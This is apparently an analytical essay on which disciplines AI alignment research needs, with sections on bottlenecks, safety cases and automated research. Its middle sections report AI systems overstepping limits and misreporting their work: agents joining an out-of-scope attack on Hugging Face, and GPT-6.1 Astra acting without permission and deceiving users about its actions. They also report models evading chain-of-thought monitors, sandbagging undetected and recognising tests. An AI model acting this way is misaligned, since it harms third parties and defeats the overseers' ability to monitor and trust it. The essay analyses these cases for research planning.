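Alignment is a young research field, a branch of machine learning, an attempt to make a dangerous technology safe, and a field funded by a few donors and companies. A forecast based on comparable fields depends on which of these classes we use. Both safety fields came to draw on a wider range of disciplines in the decades after they began. None of the three sciences counts as having done so, because computer science and cognitive science narrowed, and molecular biology narrowed before it widened. The probability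 that alignment will widen is therefore 0 per cent based on the sciences, 100 per cent based on the safety fields, and 40 per cent based on all five fields together.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class with reliable statistics. This rule gives little help for alignment. Alignment is almost the only member of the class of new fields that study rapidly changing AI systems. The five fields compared here are too few for reliable statistics, and they are included partly because historians have written about them.

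Part of the contrast also comes from how the change was measured. The evidence that computer science narrowed was the training of its researchers, whereas the histories of safety and security describe the subjects that specialists studied. Whitten, Tygar and Anderson were all computer scientists, so the range of training among computer security researchers may have widened much less than the field's concepts did. Computer science's concepts widened too, since it borrowed from psychology and economics after it had begun to train its own researchers.

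### Is alignment more like Apollo?

Some people in the alignment community think alignment is more like a complex engineering project, such as the Apollo programme, than a science in its early, preparadigmatic stage. One of their arguments is that alignment researchers, unlike scientists in a young field, mostly agree on the goal, an advanced AI that is good for humanity, but are confused about how to reach it.

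They also expect theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics. Physicists have often found a concept, such as temperature, that makes simple laws possible. If AI systems have no such laws, most of the work will remain after researchers understand the systems in outline, because getting the properties they want will require knowing the detailed mechanisms. Supporters of the comparison with engineering accept that Kuhn's description fits some parts of alignment better than others, especially interpretability, because researchers there already have real systems to examine.

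Alignment has no agreed design that would show what expertise it needs. Apollo had one after NASA decided in 1962 to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. Managers could then break the design into parts, such as a guidance computer and a docking system, and look for people who could build each one. They didn't need a tally of where past ideas came from to plan recruitment. The phrase "an AI that is good for humanity" also obscures disagreements about whose values should count, and McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers rarely address them.

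Apollo's engineers knew the laws of motion, could tell whether a landing had succeeded, and could fly the rocket without a crew first. Unlike a rocket, an AI system might behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo is also a risky example because, like the weapons in Project Hindsight, it is a known success. The Soviet Union's N1 moon rocket was complex engineering too, and all four of its launches failed.

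Even Apollo's managers did not foresee everything they needed. In 1967 a fire during a ground test of Apollo 1 killed three astronauts. Aerospace engineers had commonly worked by "fly-fix-fly", correcting faults after they appeared in use. Swuste and colleagues report that the fire showed this approach to be unacceptable for complex systems, and "first time safe" became the motto of reliability engineering. If Leveson's history is right, other engineers had been developing the necessary methods since the 1950s, before the accident led people to rely on them.

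### Alignment beside five other fields

The table compares alignment with the earlier fields on four points that affect how far ahead anyone can plan. The entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured these points consistently across the six fields.

| Field | Speed of change | Stability of the object studied | Feedback from failure | Dependence on a few companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
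| Molecular biology | Decades | High | Failed experiments, usually harmless | Low |
| Computer science | Years to decades | High for theory, low for machines | Fast and cheap | Moderate |
| Cognitive science | Decades | High | Failed experiments, often ambiguous | Low |
| Industrial safety | Decades | Moderate, since plants last for decades | Visible but deadly; disasters are rare | Low in most industries |
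| Computer security | Years | Low, since software and attackers change | Frequent, though victims may not notice | High for widely used software |
| Alignment | Months to years | Low, since new models replace old ones | Frequent for minor failures; the worst may come without warning | High |

Computer security is the closest match to alignment. Both fields deal with products that change every year and whose design a few companies control. Both must also consider an opponent that adapts, though in alignment that opponent might be the system itself rather than a person. To forecast what alignment will need in five years, I would therefore give more weight to security's history than to molecular biology's.

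Anderson's economic argument fits AI less well. Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, like writing the first copy of a large program, but many customers can switch models more easily than they could once have left Windows. That would mean AI companies gain less from being first, and some of the pressure to neglect safety would have to come from elsewhere. Economists could help settle this, which is a modest reason to want some in the field.

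Industrial safety is a better comparison for the most serious failures. Computer security specialists learn from frequent break-ins, but designers of nuclear plants can't wait for a meltdown to find out what they have missed. They need people who can identify causes from near misses and small failures. After the Flixborough explosion, the chemical engineer Kletz criticised managers who judged a plant's safety by its rate of injuries to workers, and argued that leaks and near accidents were more informative. A low rate of minor failures in an AI system could similarly mislead people about its chance of a disaster.

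### What survives the choice of class

Whether a field's range of disciplines narrows or widens depends on the class of field. Anyone who predicts either change for alignment should therefore defend the comparison they are using.

In nearly all the fields compared here, the founding disciplines remained useful after other disciplines joined or the field began to train its own people. Cognitive science is the main exception, because many computer scientists left it for AI. Machine learning will therefore probably stay useful to alignment whichever field is the best comparison, even if one more machine learning researcher would add little.

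Concepts also moved into these fields more easily than people did. Computer scientists took up mechanism design and the economics of fraud themselves, often after working with an economist or reading the subject closely. An alignment funder who expects to need economics could fund a year's collaboration between an economist and a machine learning researcher before trying to recruit many economists.

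Tallies of past contributions would have given little warning of the newcomers in either safety field. A 1995 tally for computer security would have been mostly mathematics and engineering. Published complaints gave better warning. In 1991 a US National Research Council report described defence officials' concern that the market for security was not working, and in 1993 Anderson noted the differences in liability for fraud. In industrial safety, the Windscale report blamed organisation about 20 years before Turner published his study. In both fields, specialists kept meeting a cause of failure that their methods did not address. These complaints are easier to recognise now that we know which ones mattered, and nobody has counted the similar complaints that led nowhere.

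## Are alignment's bottleneck problems changing?

Several events in 2026 suggest that alignment researchers, like safety and security specialists before them, may be encountering causes of failure that their usual methods don't address. If so, the disciplines that solved the last bottleneck may be less useful for the next one.

### Why a new bottleneck breaks the inference

Suppose that progress in alignment needs three kinds of skill: training models to behave well, testing how they behave, and explaining the results to people outside the company. Suppose also that no skill can replace another, so progress equals the scarcest of the three:

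progress = min(training, testing, explaining).

Suppose the scarcest skill limits progress in alignment. A field with 4 units of training skill, 7 of testing and 9 of explaining then makes 4 units of progress. If funders add 5 units of training skill, progress rises only to 7, because testing is now the scarcest skill, and the last two units they added have no effect.

A tally made now would attribute all of that gain to machine learning. A funder who followed it would add another unit of training skill and get no further progress, while a unit of testing skill would raise progress from 7 to 8. The tally is most misleading just after a discipline has relieved a shortage, because the discipline gets credit for the gain when more of its skill is no longer needed.

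In practice, people can partly make up for a shortage of one skill with more of another. If progress were the cube root of the product of the three amounts, another unit of training skill would add 0.30 to progress and another unit of testing skill would add 0.38. Following the tally would still mean adding the wrong skill, but the gain would be only about 0.08 smaller. Nobody has measured how well one kind of alignment work can replace another.

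The bottleneck also depends on what people want from alignment, so anyone describing a bottleneck has to specify whose progress it limits. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three aims in *Position*. Some researchers want AI systems to do their tasks reliably, some want to prevent systems from worsening social problems such as discrimination, and some want to prevent advanced systems from taking control. These aims can conflict. A language model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and spreads less misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that the same change makes a model with the wrong goals more competent.

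### Knowing what a model will do outside tests

Developers test a model before release and monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, for signs that it is planning something unwanted. Both methods looked less dependable by the end of September 2026 than they had in the spring.

In March, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models mostly failed to follow simple instructions about how to write their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). This was good news for monitoring, since a model that can't control its written reasoning will probably find it hard to keep a plan out of it.

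Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary text. It still concluded that researchers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card, the technical report published with the model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

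In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That could mean it misbehaved less or its misbehaviour was harder to spot. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions, according to the trade publication Forkast, and this favours the first explanation.

Even a perfect score would not rule out serious failures. If a model completed 54,000 representative tasks without one, we could be 95 per cent confident that it fails seriously less than about once in 18,000 tasks. A model that performs a million tasks a day could still have up to 55 serious failures daily within that limit.

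The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so this figure doesn't show that Astra's scores were too high. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a study in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that test scores could overstate how safely a model behaves in use.

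Ordinary use can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests before restoring some access. In September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

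For developers of the most capable models, this is the strongest candidate for the current bottleneck. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman later proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that the criteria at the first such level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. If companies adopted this rule, a shortage of monitoring methods would delay everything else. The rule is still only a proposal, and most of the evidence on Astra comes from its developer.

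Machine learning researchers have the most direct approach, which is to examine a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. Statisticians know how to estimate how often rare failures occur. Psychologists have decades of experience with participants who guess what a study is about and change their behaviour.

Complexity theorists can prove limits on verification that testing can't establish. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The same work shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property over an unlimited range of situations. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so researchers may still be able to check restricted systems or narrow properties.

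### Convincing outsiders that a system is safe

A developer might know that its model is safe and still be unable to convince anyone else. Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of companies' policies, lists a similar commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

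OpenAI extended the idea from deployment to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

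Much of what OpenAI wants in these documents is work for security engineers and incident investigators, and has little to do with machine learning. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes tamper-proof records of what agents did, repeated attempts to find weaknesses in the systems that contain those agents, and alerts that reach a person on call. Other measures do involve machine learning, such as removing tasks that reward cheating from the training data and tracking how often models recognise tests.

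The specialists who shifted the focus of industrial safety to management would have recognised the organisational part of the guidelines. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run would take its safety into account.

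Executives with a veto are still insiders. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the terms for Apollo. A team of six will spend four months on four claims:

- training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers
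- demanding tests don't bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If assessors can't be confident of detecting the reasoning behind subversion, a record with no attempts at it is weaker evidence. A safety case therefore needs some account of how a model behaves outside tests, and skill at presenting arguments isn't enough to produce one.

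Access also limits what the assessors can establish. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Hiring more scientists of any kind would not remove these limits, though a lawyer might negotiate better terms.

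Outsiders also lack measurements they can check. OpenAI wants to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that nobody else can verify the company's published figures because they come from its internal code, and that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another of Mowshowitz's posts. Its staff would need to know how to write a standard that competing companies can all apply.

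Regulators are another audience. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. What counts as "acceptably safe" is partly a legal judgement, and one of the three people who wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* works in a law school.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, thinks the deeper shortage is of safety culture. In an essay quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws. Few people know more about explaining a model's risks to the public, but this is the view of one former employee. Researchers in older industries also still disagree about how to change a safety culture.

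So far, poor test results have stopped a release more clearly than a weak safety case has. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI needed to improve the model's behavior, which a better-written safety case would not have done.

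### The conduct of many agents

Most safety tests examine one model at a time, but companies now run large numbers of AI agents together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

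Running more agents is enough to make such events more likely. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting something forbidden, independently of the others. A single test of one agent would almost certainly find nothing, but among 1,200 agents there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will start. Testing agents separately would also miss any tendency to follow others, because an agent that would never start an attack might still join one.

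Großmann makes a stronger claim, that well-aligned individual systems can form a harmful group. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, which found that organisations of several agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for this claim, because the agents recognised that people did not intend the attack and carried on, so those agents were already individually misaligned. The incident is better evidence that misbehaviour can spread.

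This problem limits companies that want to run many agents with little supervision. It also matters to third parties such as Hugging Face, which can defend themselves but can't retrain another company's agents. A researcher who wants to understand a single model can make progress without solving it.

Economists and game theorists study how groups coordinate, compete and collude, and social psychologists study how people follow one another into bad decisions. Their theories may not apply to AI agents, because an agent trained on human writing can sound like a person giving in to peer pressure even if something else causes its behaviour. Better isolation might also have prevented the attack even if nobody understood why the agents followed one another. OpenAI's guidelines emphasise containment, which suggests that the company's most immediate shortage was in security engineering.

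### Whose values and interests

Some critics think alignment researchers have neglected the question of what AI systems should be aligned with. Most of the 94 papers examined in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* never define values. They use people's preferences instead, following the economic theory that choices reveal what someone wants. The paper also describes a move from human raters to language models as judges, which may leave people fewer chances to contest the values a system learns. It assesses the literature using distinctions from philosophy and anthropology, such as whether there is one ultimate value or many. But its four seed papers were all about training on preferences, so the paper was likely to find a heavy reliance on preferences.

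*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who may have different aims or know things the principal doesn't. LaCroix argues that an AI system can be misaligned in three ways. Its formal objective can differ from the real one, people may be unable to see what it is doing, or it can serve some people at the expense of others.

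Predictive policing can involve all three. A system trained on biased arrest records learns the wrong objective, outsiders can't easily see how it works, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that people need institutions to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. That work needs political scientists and lawyers as much as engineers.

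In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies competing in an economy devoted to endless growth are unlikely to build AI that serves human wellbeing and the environment. They recommend ideas from post-growth economics, such as capping resource use and aiming for outcomes that are good enough instead of the maximum. Competition and speed plausibly work against safety. But O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues also claim that developing AGI in such an economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. That doesn't follow, because a company that wants to grow can still train its models to refuse some profitable requests.

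All three papers draw on or criticise economics, but each deals with a different part of it. A contracts specialist might be able to help with LaCroix's problem but not with resource caps. Applicants could not tell from a funding call for "economists" which of these problems the funder wanted solved.

Disagreement about values is hard to call a bottleneck for AI companies. It has not stopped their work, because a company can choose its own principles and train a model on them. An agreed theory of values would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, since nobody disputed that the attack was unwanted. For people harmed by a biased system, however, the main obstacle may be the choice of whose interests the system serves. Training it to follow its developer's choice more accurately would not help them.

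The question could become a bottleneck for companies too. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was capable of. If companies agreed to wait for that decision, the work would depend on a political process that nobody has designed. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair procedure, so that people don't have to agree on values first. Großmann replies that this only moves the difficulty to deciding what makes a procedure fair. He adds that AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them, so nobody could settle the question permanently.

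### What one funder chose to support

The agenda of UK AISI's Alignment Project, which includes complexity theory, economics and cognitive science, shows what one funder thought the field lacked. It dates from 2025, so the choice of disciplines can't be a reaction to Astra or to the Hugging Face attack.

The three disciplines apply unevenly to the four problems. Complexity theorists work on what a tester with limited resources can establish about a more powerful system. Economists study rules and incentives, which bear on groups of agents and on LaCroix's principal-agent problem. Cognitive scientists study the mistakes people make when they judge an AI system's work, which can affect any safety case that needs human approval.

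But the space an agenda gives a field doesn't show how much that field is needed. UK AISI favoured underrated areas, so a field could get little space because it already had enough money elsewhere. A broad agenda can also be sensible when nobody knows which skill is scarcest. If four skills are equally likely to be the scarcest, a funder who backs only one has a three in four chance of missing the bottleneck, while dividing the money equally guarantees that a quarter of it reaches the bottleneck.

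### Is it the same problem underneath?

There is a good case that nothing fundamental has changed. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines might take control, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already listed the gap between training and use, and a model that recognises tests creates a new version of it. On this view, unreadable reasoning and misbehaving groups of agents are symptoms of not knowing how to give a capable system the right goals, and researchers who respond to each new symptom will always lag behind the newest models.

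GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for this view. Astra was better than Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but its intended successor was worse than Astra at staying within scope and telling users the truth about its actions. If OpenAI had solved the underlying problem, the improvement should have lasted. However, one regression could also come from a mistake in a single training run, and OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base.

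The bottleneck on an old problem can change. In 2016, researchers who worried about the gap between training and use had no model capable enough to recognise that it was being tested, so they could not run the experiments that are now urgent. If the core view is right, funders would instead have reason to favour long-term theoretical work over urgent repairs, but this doesn't determine which discipline the theorists should come from.

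A narrower objection accepts that the four problems are new but holds that a shortage of deep machine learning skill limits progress on all of them. Finding out what a model would do outside tests requires looking inside it. The organisations that will assess OpenAI's safety claims are all technical groups, and Goodfire is sending interpretability researchers. Developers have to train agents not to follow misbehaving peers, and even a perfect statement of values is useless until someone can train a model to act on it. OpenAI calls a model's alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, ahead of monitoring. If this objection is right, recruiting philosophers or economists now would be like adding to the plentiful skills in the example above, at least until AI systems do enough of the machine learning work to ease the shortage.

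The objection is strongest for testing and weakest for values. Better training doesn't determine whose interests a policing system should serve or give an assessor permission to read internal messages. The objection also doesn't specify which machine learning skills are scarce. Someone who makes models more capable may know little about designing tests that a model won't recognise as tests.

People's disciplines probably influence which bottleneck they see. Machine learning companies emphasise training and monitoring, researchers at an institute for safe autonomy want better safety cases, and scholars of post-growth economics favour that approach. Each may be right, since specialists notice problems that others miss, but their preference for their own discipline is weak evidence of what the bottleneck is. Records of what held up delayed work would be better evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra was held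 up by the need for better behaviour, which machine learning researchers might provide. The embedded assessors are waiting for access, which only OpenAI can give them.

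## If AI systems do more of the research, which human expertise stays scarce?

Alignment research may currently lack machine learning skill more than any other, but AI systems have begun to do some of the work that requires it. Researchers who developed past alignment ideas chose the question, built and ran the experiment, and decided whether to believe the result. When ideas are counted by discipline, all these tasks are credited to one field. If AI systems take over only some of them, the field's share of past ideas is weak evidence of which of its skills people will still need.

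Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, with 80 spent on execution (writing code and running experiments), 15 on choosing and interpreting the experiments, and 5 on checking the results. If agents cut the time people spend on execution to a twentieth, the project takes 24 days. Computer scientists calculate this with Amdahl's law,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. Here p is 0.8 and s is 20, so the speed-up is 4.2. Even if execution took no human time at all, the speed-up would be only 5. Choosing and interpreting experiments would now take 63 per cent of the researcher's time instead of 15, while a recruiter who went by past projects would still look for people who are good at execution.

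### What employers say they need

MATS has asked twice what kinds of people alignment organisations want. It held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in early 2024, and 23 more interviews in late 2025. Both studies divide researchers into three types. Connectors set new agendas, Iterators run the experiments, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. MATS gave Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as examples of Connectors.

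| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | What employers expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Low, as most small organisations already had a founder with an agenda | Lower than for Iterators | More valuable within two years |
| Iterators | Highest at AI companies and small organisations | Highest for technical research | Fewer junior posts in two to five years |
| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing | More need for skill with people |

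Most of the technical organisations in the second study expected Connectors to become more valuable because AI would do more of the everyday experimental work. Interviewees had already seen experience become more important in engineering. Senior engineers noticed when an AI system had designed code badly and told it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the code and later had to rewrite it.

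MATS Research describes its findings as "interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It chose the organisations itself and doesn't say how many made up the majority. When a reader asked how well the 2024 answers had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. The people interviewed in 2024 had also disagreed about future needs. Employers can only describe the vacancies they have, and someone with a new agenda may be most useful in an organisation that doesn't exist yet. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

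*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring sources gathered in April 2026, also concludes that AI is shifting demand towards senior people. It relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it adds only a little independent support. But it shows how poorly training could match this shift, since 2,000 to 2,500 people, many of them quite junior, are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone.

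These roles are defined by skill rather than discipline, but some are easier for outsiders to fill than others. In 2024 MATS thought organisations could often hire Amplifiers from other fields, and could hire Iterators if they allowed six months or more for extra training. It considered hiring Connectors from outside nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long practice and discussion with others who do it. If employers are right about the next few years, demand will shift towards Connectors from a role that feeder disciplines can fill fairly quickly. That would be awkward for John Wentworth's plan to recruit physicists and keep them mostly apart from the existing field.

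### What AI systems can already do

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work and then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to retrain a small language model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each,

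fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5, while one that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0. Agents therefore could not succeed by working only on the easiest benchmark.

On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

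The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a funder could afford many more attempts by agents.

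The agents did much worse in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The experimenters took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days to work, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credit for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

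The two agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. The human researchers nevertheless scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

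Two papers are a very small sample. Their authors knew an AI system had written the answers, and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Both teams used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. Writing a good conference paper is harder than improving a small model's scores, which may explain part of the gap. The other obvious difference is that a program could score every attempt to fix sycophancy or deception, whereas the agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

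#### Automation inside a company

Neither experiment shows how much research AI systems do in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate for its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of the work at AL5.

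These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI development, of which alignment is a small part. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the computing power for the AI-driven part. That hints that AI may do at least as large a share of the work in safety research as elsewhere, though a single week is weak evidence. Anthropic calculated the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-made work.

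Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on private company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for a related measure, the speed-up of the staff's work. METR (2026) had also found that another Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample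 and the way it framed the questions.

### If judgement becomes scarce

Agents may make execution so easy that progress is limited by how many people can choose good problems and recognise dead ends. The rejected papers are the best evidence for this. The agents had reasonable ideas and could build anything they needed, but they couldn't tell a failed hypothesis from a poor test of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division inside the company, where running an experiment now takes almost no human time, but people keep an advantage "for now" in deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

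That advantage may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in an investigation, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent. With 129 cases, each figure could be off by eight or nine points. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the improvement over five months is more informative than the 64 per cent itself, which doesn't mean that the model has better judgement overall.

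Chen and colleagues tested the effect of human direction more directly. Agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. But people had already defined the problems and chosen the benchmarks, so the agents didn't need to decide what was worth fixing. Once someone has decided that, agents may not need help choosing a method.

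If judgement does become scarce, specialists from other fields could gain. Until now, an economist with an idea about how AI agents collude has needed years of programming practice or a collaborator who had it. With capable agents, the economist could test the idea directly. Machine learning's large share of past work would then partly reflect a barrier that no longer existed. The agents' weakness also suggests looking for experimental psychologists and biologists, who learn to ask whether a negative result means that the hypothesis is wrong or that the experiment was too small. This habit should carry over to alignment better than knowledge of a particular theory.

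Using AI agents to run experiments might also leave fewer people with good research judgement later. MATS found in 2024 that Iterators often develop research taste by running many experiments, and that experienced ones can move into Connector roles. If organisations stop hiring juniors because agents do that work, fewer people will get this practice. No single employer has much reason to pay for it, since a trained researcher can leave for a competitor. Funders who expect to need senior researchers may have to support junior ones, even when agents could run the same experiments for less money.

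### If models supply other fields' knowledge too

An AI system trained on much of the published literature has covered more economics than most machine learning researchers, and more machine learning than most economists. If it can also identify which theory fits a new problem, alignment researchers could borrow from other disciplines without recruiting anyone from them. The number of disciplines that alignment concepts come from might then rise each year while researchers' training became less varied.

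The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did depend on written knowledge. When the experimenters removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7 per cent of the possible improvement, down from 29.4 per cent. The experimenters ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. Human ideas didn't help, which is also consistent with models already having the relevant knowledge.

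But AI systems that have read other fields' work don't necessarily use it. On most problems, the agents settled on whatever approach dominated the machine learning literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on preferences between answers.

Researchers can push agents away from these habits. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate behavioural audit, the newer method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A high novelty score also doesn't mean an idea came from another discipline, since a new method can still be ordinary machine learning.

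More importantly, all 28 researchers in the comparison worked on technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their ideas probably came from much the same literature as the agents'. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a psychologist who studies flattery could have added on sycophancy.

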